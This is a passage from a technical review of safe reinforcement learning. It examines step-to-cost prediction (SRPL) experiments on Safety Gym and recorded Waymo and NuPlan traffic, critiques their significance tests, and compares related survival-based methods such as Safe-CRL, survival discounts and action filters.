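| Transferred and frozen | Faster than plain CPO, but a lower final return than a newly trained model |
| Newly trained on PointGoal1 | Better final return than the frozen model |
| Transferred, then fine-tuned | Similar final return to the new model, and within the limit sooner |

The frozen model eventually fell behind because the two tasks have different cost distributions. It had learned to predict costs from moving objects and wrong buttons, neither of which exists in PointGoal1. Fine-tuning apparently corrected these predictions while keeping the early benefit.

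In the second set they also transferred the policy, which made plain CPO learn faster than it did from scratch. Adding the frozen S2C model gave a further large improvement, and fine-tuning that model improved both the learning speed and the costs again. However, the SRPL agent's transferred policy had trained with the S2C output on PointButton1, while plain CPO's had trained without it. The SRPL agent may therefore have started with a better policy, and part of its lead could come from that rather than from the transferred predictions.

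In another experiment, Mani and colleagues trained on PointButton1 with a cost limit of 10, then moved the policy and the frozen S2C model to PointGoal1 with other limits. The SRPL agent again clearly outperformed CPO with a transferred policy. An S2C model's labels are just the number of steps to the next cost, so a designer doesn't have to relabel anything when the limit changes. But the limit does affect how the agent behaves, and therefore how soon costs tend to come. The experiment suggests that this effect was small enough for the old predictions to remain useful.

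Both experiments transferred the S2C model from PointButton1 to PointGoal1, the easier task. PointButton1 also contains hazard zones, so the model had already learned about the only thing that PointGoal1 penalizes. Transfer in the opposite direction would be a harder test, because a model trained on PointGoal1 would never have encountered a moving object that incurs a cost. A frozen copy might predict that the robot was safe just before such an object hit it.

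The comparison on PointGoal1 does not count the many hazards the agent drove through on PointButton1 while training its S2C model. Leaving them out is reasonable if the first task takes place in a simulator and the second in the real world, or if one S2C model serves many later tasks.

### Lidar, depth images and colour images

On PointGoal1, Mani and colleagues also replaced the lidar with depth images or colour images. Costs are again per 100 steps:

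| Sensor | Return, CPO | Return, CPO with SRPL | Cost rate, CPO | Cost rate, CPO with SRPL | Change in cost rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lidar | 6.45 ± 2.91 | 11.63 ± 2.28 | 1.61 ± 0.12 | 1.49 ± 0.03 | −7% |
| Depth | 3.78 ± 2.41 | 9.44 ± 3.86 | 1.91 ± 0.48 | 1.66 ± 0.10 | −13% |
| Colour | 2.54 ± 1.84 | 8.13 ± 4.46 | 2.00 ± 0.33 | 1.70 ± 0.37 | −15% |

Images made the task harder for both agents. CPO with SRPL earned a higher average reward from colour images than plain CPO did from lidar, but the results for colour images vary so widely that the difference could easily be due to chance.

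The paper prints larger reductions in the cost rate: 19.67% for lidar, 27.47% for depth and 30.01% for colour. These don't follow from the cost rates in the same table, which give the 7%, 13% and 15% above. They do match the reduction in the part of the cost rate above 1.0, the value that corresponds to the limit of 10 per episode. With lidar, this excess fell from 0.61 to 0.49, or by 19.67%. The excess is a sensible thing to measure, but a reader would take the printed figures for reductions in the total, which are only about half as large or less. (The table also gives plain CPO a return of 6.45 with lidar, compared with 6.25 in the main results.)

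The spreads are wide here too. If they are also standard deviations over five runs, the differences in return are about 2.6 to 3.1 standard errors. The differences in cost rate are about 2.2 standard errors for lidar and 1.1 and 1.3 for the two kinds of image. The data support a gain in reward with every sensor, but they are too noisy to establish that SRPL made the image-based agents safer.

### From simulators to machines

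All of these results come from simulators, some of which differ greatly from the real problem. The hazard zones in Safety Gym have no physical effect on the robot. *MetaDrive* trades realistic images for speed. Rajeswaran and colleagues modelled the physics of their simulated hand carefully, but noted that they had yet to demonstrate success on real hardware. The controller of a real hand would also have to estimate the position of the pen, which the simulator provides exactly.

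The number of failures during training would also be an obstacle, even with SRPL. Training in a simulator and transferring the S2C model, as in the button experiment, would be more realistic, but Mani and colleagues did not test this on a physical robot.

Success in one simulator may not carry over to another. When Keswani and Bhattacharyya later tested SRPL on recorded city traffic, adding it to CPO lowered the success rate.

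## Results on recorded city traffic

As of December 2026, only one other group appears to have tested SRPL. In 2025, Keswani and Bhattacharyya trained agents with and without it on traffic recorded on real streets. SRPL usually reduced costs on one of their two datasets but made several agents worse on the other.

### From recordings to a driving test

The recordings come from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset and NuPlan, two large collections of real driving data. The Waymo scenarios average 85 vehicles, 12 pedestrians and a route of 130 metres. The NuPlan scenarios, all from Boston, average 52 vehicles, 22 pedestrians and a route of 90 metres. Keswani and Bhattacharyya replayed the scenarios in MetaDrive and let the agent drive one of the cars. Each run starts from a recorded situation but is still a simulation, because the other road users react to the agent's car.

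The agent receives the state of its own car, the distances to the edges of the road, 120 lidar readings and ten points along its route. It incurs a cost of 2 at each time step in which the car crashes or is off the road.

The study covers five on-policy algorithms: CPO, TRPO-PID, CRPO, PPO-Lagrangian and P3O, which adds a penalty to PPO's objective when the cost is over the limit. The first three also appear in the original SRPL experiments. For each dataset, the agents trained on 5,000 scenarios for 3.84 million steps, with four random seeds, and then drove 1,000 others. An average Waymo route takes 130 steps at 10 metres per second and ten decisions a second. The S2C model has a 60-step horizon, so the labels for nearly half the states would reach past the end of the scenario.

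### Better on Waymo, mixed on NuPlan

In this table, the first number in each cell is the result without SRPL and the second is the result with it:

| Algorithm | Waymo: cost | Waymo: success | NuPlan: cost | NuPlan: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 2.00 → 1.52 | 0.88 → 0.82 | 3.26 → 1.33 | 0.79 → 0.78 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 2.03 → 1.54 | 0.81 → 0.90 | 1.57 → 1.15 | 0.72 → 0.66 |
| TRPO-PID | 1.15 → 1.22 | 0.67 → 0.92 | 2.49 → 5.17 | 0.52 → 0.71 |
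| CRPO | 2.61 → 1.60 | 0.82 → 0.83 | 1.56 → 3.52 | 0.92 → 0.74 |
| P3O | 1.96 → 1.25 | 0.89 → 0.93 | 3.24 → 2.75 | 0.78 → 0.85 |

On the Waymo scenarios, SRPL reduced the cost of every algorithm except TRPO-PID and raised the success rate of every algorithm except CPO. On NuPlan it more than doubled the cost of TRPO-PID and CRPO, and the vehicle reached its destination less often with three of the five algorithms. Only P3O improved on both measures in both datasets.

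TRPO-PID accounts for much of the gain in success rate. Without SRPL, it had the lowest success rate on both datasets, and it gained the most from adding SRPL, 25 percentage points on Waymo and 19 on NuPlan. The other four algorithms gained an average of 2 points on Waymo and lost an average of 4.5 on NuPlan.

All the agents had much higher costs than the human drivers. When Keswani and Bhattacharyya replayed the recorded human drives, the average cost was 0.16 on Waymo and 0.07 on NuPlan, while the best agent on each dataset had a cost of 1.15. The paper doesn't give the cost limit used in training, so a reader can't tell which agents met it.

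### Why did CPO get worse?

In the original driving task, SRPL raised CPO's success rate from 9% to 47% and cut its total cost during training by about a quarter. On Waymo, SRPL lowered both CPO's cost and its success rate, and Keswani and Bhattacharyya conclude that it made CPO too conservative. They suggest that CPO's limit on how far each update can change the policy may work poorly with the predictions in high-dimensional environments, where constraints interact in more complex ways.

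This explanation has some problems. TRPO-PID limits its updates in much the same way, yet its success rate rose more than any other algorithm's. CPO also left the road in 21% of Waymo scenarios with SRPL and 16% without it, though one would expect a more cautious driver to leave the road less often. On NuPlan the success rate fell by only one point, which was not statistically significant.

A simpler possibility is that CPO had less to gain on Waymo, where it already succeeded in 88% of scenarios without SRPL. Almost any help with learning could have made a large difference to a success rate of 9%. CRPO fits the same pattern, since SRPL raised its success rate from 22% to 53% in the experiments of Mani and colleagues but lowered it from 92% to 74% on NuPlan. Higher starting success rates could explain why the gains shrank, but not why some agents got worse.

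### Driving in the other dataset

Keswani and Bhattacharyya also tested each agent on the dataset it had not trained on, without any further training:

| Algorithm | NuPlan to Waymo: cost | NuPlan to Waymo: success | Waymo to NuPlan: cost | Waymo to NuPlan: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 2.12 → 2.63 | 0.76 → 0.72 | 2.13 → 0.86 | 0.79 → 0.83 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 3.49 → 1.45 | 0.75 → 0.60 | 2.85 → 1.61 | 0.65 → 0.49 |
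| TRPO-PID | 2.95 → 5.43 | 0.42 → 0.69 | 9.70 → 3.25 | 0.56 → 0.65 |
| CRPO | 7.61 → 3.81 | 0.90 → 0.71 | 2.50 → 4.56 | 0.75 → 0.77 |
| P3O | 2.22 → 2.68 | 0.74 → 0.92 | 3.23 → 1.79 | 0.75 → 0.56 |

The paper concludes that SRPL helps agents generalize to unfamiliar traffic, although the benefit varies by algorithm and measure. The best evidence is that SRPL lowered the cost for four of the five algorithms when agents were trained on Waymo and tested on NuPlan. CPO with SRPL did better on NuPlan after training on Waymo than after training on NuPlan itself, with a cost of 0.86 instead of 1.33 and a success rate of 83% instead of 78%.

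The success rates don't support the conclusion. One way to measure generalization is to test agents on one dataset and compare those trained on it with those trained on the other. On Waymo, the average success rate of agents trained on NuPlan was 10 points lower without SRPL and 15 points lower with it. On NuPlan, the average for agents trained on Waymo was 5 points lower without SRPL and 9 points lower with it. The gap was therefore larger with SRPL on both datasets.

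P3O, the most consistent algorithm in the first table, improved on only one measure in each direction here. SRPL reduced PPO-Lagrangian's cost in all four settings, but it also lowered the success rate in three of them, by 6 to 16 points. Keswani and Bhattacharyya recommend combining the two for safety-critical use. Such an agent could be useful if a failed trip does little harm, but this looks like the usual trade-off between performance and safety, which SRPL was supposed to improve.

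Transfer also worked better from Waymo to NuPlan than in the other direction. The paper attributes this to the greater variety of the Waymo scenarios. That may be right, but the datasets also differ in many other ways.

### Noise in the lidar

SRPL seemed to help most when the sensors were unreliable. Keswani and Bhattacharyya added normally distributed errors to the lidar readings and tested the Waymo agents on 500 scenarios at each noise level. CPO's cost rose from about 2 to more than 10 even at fairly low noise levels, but with SRPL it stayed below 3 at every level tested. The other algorithms also had lower costs and higher rewards with SRPL at low to moderate noise, so the cars did not lower their costs simply by standing still.

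To look for the cause, they compared CPO's actions on 100 observations with and without noise. The readings run from 0 to 1 and cover 50 metres, so noise of 0.01 corresponds to typical errors of half a metre, and noise of 0.1 to five metres. They report that SRPL reduced the variance of the actions by 3.5 "percentage points" (presumably percent) at the lower noise level and 79.7 at the higher one.

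This only partly supports the paper's idea that the prediction steadies the policy, because the effect at 0.01 is very small. If CPO's cost had already risen sharply at that level, steadier actions could hardly explain why SRPL's had not. Steady actions also aren't necessarily good, since a policy that didn't use the lidar would be unaffected by the noise too. Comparing the S2C outputs with and without noise would show whether the prediction itself stays stable.

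The test also provides little evidence about safety in bad weather. Rain and fog can cause errors in many readings at once, and Keswani and Bhattacharyya acknowledge that they still need to test more realistic sensor faults.

### What the significance tests measure

Of the 40 comparisons in the two tables above, the paper marks 29 as statistically significant at the 5% level. SRPL was better in 19 of these and worse in 10. Keswani and Bhattacharyya did not correct for the number of tests, arguing that each algorithm is a separate question. Even without a correction, we would expect only about two of 40 valid tests to be significant by chance if SRPL had no effect.

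The larger problem is that the sample in these tests consists of scenarios rather than training runs. For each algorithm, the researchers paired the results with and without SRPL on the same 1,000 scenarios and applied the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences by size and checks whether the positive or the negative ones dominate. A significant result is evidence that the two sets of trained networks would perform differently on more scenarios of the same kind, but not that SRPL caused the difference, because two agents that differ only in their random training seeds can also perform differently on 1,000 scenarios.

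The study used four seeds, but each success rate in the table may come from a single trained agent. Nearly all the reported spreads in success match the standard deviation of a variable that is either 0 or 1. For a success rate of 0.81, that is √(0.81 × 0.19) = 0.39, the figure in the paper. If each scenario's result were an average over four runs, the spread would be smaller unless the runs agreed on almost every scenario.

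#### An effect size that is too large

The reported effect sizes are also hard to reconcile with 1,000 pairs. The paper defines the effect size as

$$r = \frac{|z|}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where n is the sample size and z is the test statistic. It counts any value of 0.5 or more as large. If success is either 0 or 1, every change has the same size and therefore the same rank. Let g be the number of scenarios that went from failure to success when the agent had SRPL, and l the number that went the other way. The test statistic is then

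$$z = \frac{g - l}{\sqrt{g + l}}$$

PPO-Lagrangian's success rate on Waymo rose from 0.81 to 0.90, so of the 1,000 scenarios, about 90 more improved (g) than got worse (l). The statistic z is largest if l = 0, which gives z = √90 = 9.5 and r = 9.5/√1000 = 0.30, but the paper reports r = 0.85.

One likely explanation is that n left out the scenarios whose outcome didn't change. The paper doesn't name the software used for the test, but SciPy, a common Python library, discards such pairs by default. With n = g + l, the formula becomes

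$$r = \frac{|g - l|}{g + l}$$

and r = 0.85 would mean that about 98 scenarios improved and 8 got worse. Over all 1,000 pairs, the effect size would then be 0.28, which the paper's own scale classes as small.

An effect size calculated without the unchanged pairs measures how one-sided the changes were, not how common they were. If SRPL had turned ten failures into successes and changed nothing else, r would be 1, higher than any value in the paper, even though the success rate would have risen by only one percentage point.

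#### Results that don't fit the test

Some of the significance marks are puzzling as well. P3O's success rate on Waymo rose from 0.89 to 0.93 with SRPL, but the paper doesn't mark the increase as significant. There were about 110 failures without SRPL and 70 with it, so at most 180 scenarios changed outcome. With 40 more successes, z is at least 40/√180, or 3.0, above the 1.96 needed for significance. The spread given for the 0.89 is a little too small for that success rate, so either the rate or the spread may be a misprint.

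On NuPlan, CPO's cost fell from 3.26 to 1.33 and PPO-Lagrangian's fell from 1.57 to 1.15, but only PPO-Lagrangian's reduction is marked as significant. Based on the spreads in the table, CPO's reduction is at least seven standard errors, whatever the correlation between the paired results. PPO-Lagrangian's is less than two if they are uncorrelated. A rank test can disagree with a comparison of averages because a few very costly scenarios affect the average much more than the ranks. But the contrast here is large enough to warrant some caution about the marks on the cost figures.

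### How much do training runs differ?

A better test would treat each training run as one observation. The paper gives no results for individual runs, but Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, used the same simulator and code library to train ten PPO-Lagrangian agents that differed only in their random seeds. In dense traffic, the share of episodes in which the cost exceeded four times the limit ranged from 14% to 60% across agents. They also trained two groups of agents with the same settings, and the groups' averages differed by 7 to 8 percentage points at each of three difficulty levels.

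The standard deviation across the ten agents was 12 points. Some of that came from testing each agent on only 50 episodes, and without that sampling noise it would be roughly 10. If success rates on recorded traffic vary about as much from run to run, the difference between two single runs would have a standard deviation of about 14 points even if SRPL had no effect. For the difference between two four-run averages, it would be about 7 points.

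The typical (root-mean-square) change in success across the 20 comparisons in the two tables is also 14 points. If each result comes from one trained agent, random variation between runs could therefore explain all the gains and losses. If each result is an average over four agents, the changes are larger than chance would usually produce, and SRPL probably helps some algorithms and harms others. This is a rough guide because Tetteh and Fleming measured costly episodes rather than arrivals and did not use recorded traffic.

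Chance could also help explain why weak agents gained and strong ones lost. If an agent does badly because of an unlucky seed, a second agent will usually do better, with or without SRPL, and the reverse is true for a lucky seed. TRPO-PID's success rate rose in all four settings, but this is weaker evidence against chance than four separate results would be. The transfer tests reused the same trained agents, so there are only two separate comparisons.

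Detecting a small effect would take many more runs. If the standard deviation between runs is 10 points, each agent needs about 32 runs for a 5-point difference in success to reach two standard errors. Each run took Keswani and Bhattacharyya 12 to 20 hours on a shared graphics processor, so those 64 runs would take about 800 to 1,300 hours for one algorithm on one dataset.

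## Other ways to learn from the time to failure

SRPL gives its forecast to the policy as an extra input, which the policy must learn how to use. Other researchers have put the time to failure into the learning objective or the discount factor, or used it to correct the agent's actions. Most of them reduce the time to failure to a single number, and several report large gains over methods that ignore it.

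### Why a path that ends in a fall can look good

Li and colleagues train robots to reach goals in tasks where a fall or a collision ends the episode. Their method, Safe-CRL, extends contrastive reinforcement learning, which needs no hand-designed reward. The contrastive algorithm takes a state and an action from a recorded trajectory, draws a random later state from the same trajectory, and treats that later state as a goal that the action helped to reach. A critic learns to score the state and action higher when paired with this goal than with a goal from another trajectory. The policy then learns to choose actions that score highly for its own goal.

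The algorithm draws the state h steps ahead with probability (1 − γ)γ^(h−1). With γ = 0.99, the average draw is 100 steps ahead. If the robot falls after ten steps, most draws would land after the fall, where there is no state to use. The standard algorithm therefore draws only from the steps before the fall and rescales their probabilities to add up to 1. Rescaling discards the probability that a draw lands before the fall. This probability is the survival mass Z, the weighted sum of the survival function introduced earlier. For a single trajectory with L steps before the fall, Z is 1 − γ^L, which is about 0.10 for 10 steps and 0.99 for 500.

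Suppose one action makes the robot lunge at the goal. It is inside the goal region from step 6 to step 10 and falls at step 11. Another action starts a steady walk that reaches the goal at step 81, and the robot then stays there indefinitely. The correct value of each action is the probability that a draw lands on the goal before any failure:

| | Lunge | Walk |
|---|---|---|
| Correct value | 0.047 | 0.448 |
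| Survival mass | 0.096 | 1 |
| Value after rescaling | 0.487 | 0.448 |

The rescaled value is higher for the lunge, although its correct value is only about a tenth of the walk's. A robot trained this way may rush to its goal and fall there. In harder tasks it may never reach the goal, because the short, failing trajectories that fill the replay buffer early in training look like good examples. SRPL is meant to prevent the opposite problem, overcaution.

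The correct value is the survival mass Z times the rescaled value, so its logarithm is the sum of their logarithms. The critic's score already estimates the logarithm of the rescaled value, apart from a term that is the same for every action. Safe-CRL adds log Z to this score when it updates the policy. In the example, this lowers the lunge's score from −0.72 to −3.07 and leaves the walk's at −0.80, so the walk now ranks higher.

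Safe-CRL also makes a smaller correction to the critic's loss. If an action sometimes leads to a quick fall and sometimes to a long walk, rescaling each trajectory separately gives the short ones too much influence on the average. Safe-CRL undoes this by multiplying each example's loss by 1 − γ^L.

A small extra network learns Z from yes-or-no answers. For each recorded state and action, the algorithm draws a random horizon and checks whether the robot lasted longer than that without failing. The average answer is Z, so the network needs no bins. Li and colleagues also tried learning Z from the estimate for the next state, but this method did much worse on two of the tasks they tested and about as well on the others. They count a horizon that extends past the time limit as survived, the same optimistic shortcut as in the S2C labels. For a state 100 steps before the limit, this affects 37%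 of the draws.

### More time at the goal, sometimes fewer goals reached

The experiments cover 12 simulated tasks with wheeled, four-legged and humanoid robots. Li and colleagues made the walking tasks harder by reducing ground friction and weakening the humanoid's motors. They compared Safe-CRL with the same contrastive method without the corrections, using five random seeds and episodes of up to 1,000 steps. In this selection of results, the first number is for the uncorrected method and the second is for Safe-CRL. Goal coverage is the share of episodes in which the robot reached the goal at least once.

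| Task | Steps at the goal | Steps survived | Goal coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant Goal | 276.8 → 684.0 | 422 → 911 | 87% → 81% |
| Ant H-Maze | 390.6 → 413.0 | 587 → 796 | 58% → 54% |
| Ant Big Maze | 122.1 → 370.5 | 300 → 768 | 62% → 52% |
| Humanoid Goal | 22.2 → 266.4 | 146 → 386 | 61% → 79% |
| Humanoid Big Pitfall | 8.2 → 474.1 | 112 → 647 | 31% → 67% |
| Point Goal | 1.9 → 2.0 | 555 → 632 | 82% → 83% |

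Average survival and time at the goal rose in all 12 tasks, though time at the goal rose only slightly in three of them. Coverage fell by 4 to 11 percentage points in five tasks, all with the four-legged Ant.

Measuring time at the goal favours a method that keeps robots upright, because the goal in the walking tasks doesn't move and a robot that has reached it adds to its time with every step it stays standing there. If the task were to visit as many goals as possible, the Ant results would be mixed. The humanoid results would still be clearly better, since those robots survived longer and reached more goals.

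Adding the log Z term accounted for most of the improvement. In a test with smaller networks, the humanoid spent 14 steps at the goal without either correction, 28 with only the weighted critic loss, 289 with only the log Z term and 297 with both. The pattern was similar on the two Ant tasks.

These are large effects, but neither comparison method was designed for safety. The other method, SAC with relabelled goals, did substantially worse than Safe-CRL on the four tasks where Li and colleagues tested it. The study therefore shows that accounting for failure helps contrastive learning a great deal, but not how Safe-CRL compares with constrained algorithms such as CPO. It also doesn't apply to costs that don't end the episode, as they acknowledge.

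### Survival as a discount

A discount factor of 0.99 has the same effect as a 1% chance at every step that the episode ends. A designer can replace that fixed chance with the agent's actual risk. Nanayakkara (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning For Survival*, did this for intensive-care patients with sepsis. If h(s,a) is the probability that a patient in state s dies within the next hour after treatment a, the probability of surviving the whole stay under the best later treatment is

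$$Q_S(s,a) = \bigl(1 - h(s,a)\bigr)\, \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{a'} Q_S(s',a')\right]$$

with a value of 1 on release and 0 at death. A patient who faces a 1% hazard every hour for 48 hours has a value of 0.99^48, or 0.62. The equation is ordinary Q-learning with a different discount for each state and treatment, so it works with existing algorithms.

Nanayakkara tested it on the records of 18,472 patients, 1,828 of whom died. The values clearly separated survivors from non-survivors, whereas under a standard reward of +1 for release and −1 for death, the median value in the last 24 hours before death was above 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1. However, deaths made up a far larger share of the hazard network's training samples than of the records, where they are 0.07% of states. Without a correction, the hazards are too high and the values are not true survival probabilities. It is also impossible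 to tell from the records whether patients would have done better under the learned treatments, and Nanayakkara doesn't claim that they would have.

### Violations that shorten the future

Milosevic and colleagues use a similar discount for violations that don't end the episode. In their framework, stochastic decision horizons, a violation of size c multiplies the probability of continuing by α(s,a) = e^(−λc). The same factor multiplies both the reward at that step and the value of everything after it:

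$$Q(s,a) = \alpha(s,a)\, r(s,a) + \gamma\, \alpha(s,a)\, \mathbb{E}\left[Q(s',a')\right]$$

With λ = 0.2, a violation of size 1 gives α = 0.82, so the agent loses 18% of its present and future reward. With γ = 0.99, committing such a violation at every step shrinks the agent's effective horizon from 100 steps to about five. The simulation continues as normal.

This deters the agent only if it expects positive future reward. An agent that expects a future reward of −10 would benefit from cutting it short, so the theory assumes that rewards are never negative. Adding a constant η to every reward strengthens the deterrent, because the agent collects the constant only while it survives. Milosevic and colleagues prove that η acts as the Lagrange multiplier for a constraint on the average survival probability. If a single violation reduced α to zero, this average would equal the survival mass in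 Safe-CRL for the same policy and starting point.

The algorithms AS-SAC and VT-MPO build on this idea. Both also discourage the policy from moving too far from a reference policy. This pressure weakens as survival falls in AS-SAC, but not in VT-MPO.

#### Walking with simulated muscles

The main application is human walking. The reward is 1 minus muscular effort, and the violations include walking too slowly or too fast, hitting the ground too hard and straining the joints. Milosevic and colleagues compared VT-MPO with Effort Weight Adaptation (EWA), which adjusts the penalty on effort during training. The table gives the best match with recorded human gait, averaged over three seeds, and the number of training steps at which it occurred:

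| Body model | VT-MPO | EWA |
|---|---|---|
| 18 muscles, two-dimensional | 75.9% at 4 million | 75.8% at 20 million |
| 22 muscles | 70.1% at 31 million | 69.3% at 41 million |
| 90 muscles | 62.9% at 21 million | 64.6% at 90 million |

The two methods produced equally realistic gaits, but VT-MPO trained more steadily. The earlier peaks are less informative, since neither method trains on the gait match and it can rise and fall during training. The match still affected training indirectly, because the researchers searched for the violation thresholds that gave the highest match, and EWA's original developers had tuned its weights for the same purpose.

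In one check relevant to calibration, a separate critic estimated the average survival probability on the 22-muscle model at 0.60, but simulated episodes gave 0.69.

#### Safety Gymnasium

After a million steps, VT-MPO met the cost limit of 25 on six of eight tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a newer version of Safety Gym, and AS-SAC met it on five of the same tasks. On all but one of the six, either VT-MPO or AS-SAC also earned the most reward of any method that met the limit. On CarButton, however, both had costs above 300. CPO had a cost of 41 there but earned no reward.

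The choice of λ mattered little on HalfCheetah, a two-legged running robot, where AS-SAC kept the cost below 3 and the return between about 2,770 and 2,920 for every value from 0.05 to 0.5. On PointGoal, however, raising λ from 0.005 to 0.05 cut the cost from 46 to 23 but also cut the return from 27 to about zero. Fixed penalties have a similar problem. AS-SAC achieved the return of about 18 mentioned earlier, with a cost of 23, by raising λ gradually over three million steps.

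Milosevic and colleagues also tested whether the costs of an unconstrained agent followed the exponential pattern under which average survival determines total cost. Ant and HalfCheetah came closest, and both algorithms did well on them. CarButton and RacecarCircle didn't fit the pattern, yet on RacecarCircle AS-SAC earned by far the most reward of the methods that met the limit. The pattern indicates when survival can be used in place of total cost, but it doesn't reliably predict whether training will succeed.

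### Correcting the robot's action

Ju and colleagues use their prediction to change what a four-legged robot does. Their safety score is an ensemble's pessimistic estimate of the chance that the robot gets through the next H steps without failing, given its state and proposed action.

A filter then limits how fast this score may fall. With the settings in the paper, it may lose at most half of its margin above 0.5 in one step, so a score of 0.9 has to be followed by at least 0.7. If the proposed action u₀ would give a lower score, the filter replaces it with

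$$u = u_0 + \frac{g}{\lVert a \rVert^2 + \sigma^2/\lambda_s}\, a$$

Here g is the shortfall in the score, a is the gradient of the score with respect to the action, σ is the disagreement within the ensemble and λ_s is a constant. Suppose the score needs to be 0.7 but would be 0.6, and it rises by 0.5 for each unit of a single motor command. Ignoring σ, the filter raises the command by 0.2. The formula is quick to compute, whereas many filters solve an optimization problem at every step.

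When the networks disagree more, σ is larger and the correction is smaller. This avoids large corrections based on an unreliable gradient, though it may seem odd in a safety filter. With λ_s = 1,000, the effect should be slight if the scores are probabilities.

The filter also runs during training. An extra loss term penalizes the distance between the policy's action and the corrected one, so the policy gradually learns to propose actions that need no correction.

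Ju and colleagues compared the system with PPO trained under varied physical conditions, and with the same PPO plus a neural control barrier function, a learned filter that looks only one step ahead. Under random errors in the motor commands, plain PPO's success rate fell sharply even when the errors were infrequent. Both filtered versions did much better, and the new one did best, especially when errors were frequent. Under strong pushes, all three success rates fell more gradually, and the ranking was the same. The gap between plain PPO and the new method was larger on uneven ground, which the robots had not encountered in training.

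The longer horizon probably contributed to the advantage over the one-step filter, since the method was also less robust when its own horizon was one step. But the two filters also differ in other ways, including the ensemble and the extra loss term, so the comparison doesn't show that the horizon accounts for the whole difference.

Another comparison tests how the timing of the labels affects the warnings. SafeFall, a fall predictor for humanoid robots, labels roughly the first two-thirds of an episode as safe and only the last tenth of a second before a fall as unsafe. Its output tends to drop abruptly just before the fall. The results under strong pushes were:

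| | Flat ground: new critic | Flat ground: SafeFall | Uneven ground: new critic | Uneven ground: SafeFall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures missed | 8.0% | 16.8% | 17.6% | 24.8% |
| False alarms | 7.4% | 1.6% | 6.1% | 1.3% |
| Warning before a failure | 30 steps | 12 steps | 25 steps | 17 steps |

The new critic gave earlier warnings and missed fewer failures, but raised more false alarms. The full system with this critic also kept the robot upright more often than SafeFall did when the robot was pushed, though not when the motor commands contained errors. The early warnings may be partly excess caution. If the critic used the recommended horizon of 25 steps, an average warning of 30 steps means that many warnings began in states labeled "safe". The paper's figures are also inconsistent. It reports an accuracy of about 62% for both predictors on flat ground, but the new critic's error rates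 of 8.0% and 7.4% imply an accuracy above 90%.

### Safety features without a time distribution

A network can also learn to represent danger without predicting when a failure will happen. In *Feasibility Consistent Representation Learning for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Cen, Yao and colleagues (2024) argue that costs are harder to estimate than rewards because they are sparse. Their method trains features of the state on a safety measure that is easier to learn than the raw cost. It outperformed earlier ways of learning features, both on tasks with images and on tasks with ordinary sensor readings.

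*Enhance Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning with Contrastive Representation Learning* (Doan, Le and Ta, 2025) trains a network to place safe states near each other and far from unsafe ones. A state is unsafe if it is a violation or if some action there could cause one at the next step. Unlike the distribution of steps to cost, this label doesn't depend on the agent's policy. A state two or more steps from a violation is labelled safe, which matters little in the paper's grid worlds because the agent can always turn away from the lava.

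They use these features to fix an overcautious filter. The original filter learns from related tasks which actions tend to be bad, and usually rejects any action with a below-average value. Almost every state has such an action, so the filter interferes even where there is no danger. In the new version, the agent compares its state with a sample of stored unsafe states and uses the filter only if its state is close to them.

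On three grid worlds with lava, the original filter kept the agent near its starting point, where it earned no reward. With the new version, the agent reached the goal, and it earned more than with any other method on two of the three maps, though with high variance over only three seeds. It entered the lava more often than with the original filter but much less often than agents without a filter. The filter had learned from two of the three test maps, so the results are weak evidence of how it handles unfamiliar dangers. But they show that a simple signal of where caution is needed can keep an agent from being too cautious.

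### One number or the whole distribution

These methods use their measures of danger in different ways:

| Method | Measure of danger | Where it enters | In use after training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SRPL | Probability of a cost in each bin of steps | Policy's input | Yes |
| Li and colleagues | Chance of outliving a random horizon | Objective | No |
| Nanayakkara | Chance of death in the next hour | Discount | No |
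| Milosevic and colleagues | Continuation probability, calculated from each violation | Reward and discount | No |
| Ju and colleagues | Chance of no failure within H steps | Correction to the action | Yes |
| Doan and colleagues | Closeness to known unsafe states | Decision to filter an action | Only for exploration |

The effect of an error depends on where the method uses the measure. A false alarm in the filter of Ju and colleagues changes the robot's action immediately, whereas an SRPL policy can learn to ignore a forecast that is often wrong. In Safe-CRL, a wrong estimate of Z can lead the policy to learn bad behavior during training, but it can't directly change the trained robot's actions at each step.

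The single numbers also don't show when a failure would happen. Survival mass, like any discounted score, can be the same for a small immediate risk and a larger distant one. A 25-step critic gives a certain fall the same score whether it is two steps away or twenty.

This loss may not matter for Safe-CRL, because its objective needs only Z. Predicting the whole distribution could still help if it made Z easier to learn. The timing is more useful to an action filter, since a fall in three steps calls for a stronger correction than a fall in twenty.

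None of the studies of Safe-CRL, stochastic decision horizons, the H-step critic and the contrastive features compares its own measure with a full distribution of the time to failure. Their results show that one number can be enough for a large improvement, but they don't show whether a full distribution would improve on it.

The comparison would be fairly easy to run. A designer could replace the H-step critic with a network that predicts 25 separate hazards. The product of the terms 1 − h_k would give the same kind of score, so the designer could run the filter first unchanged and then with access to the timing. Safe-CRL would need a longer forecast because, with γ = 0.99, 45% of its random horizons are longer than 80 steps, the longest forecast of any S2C model.
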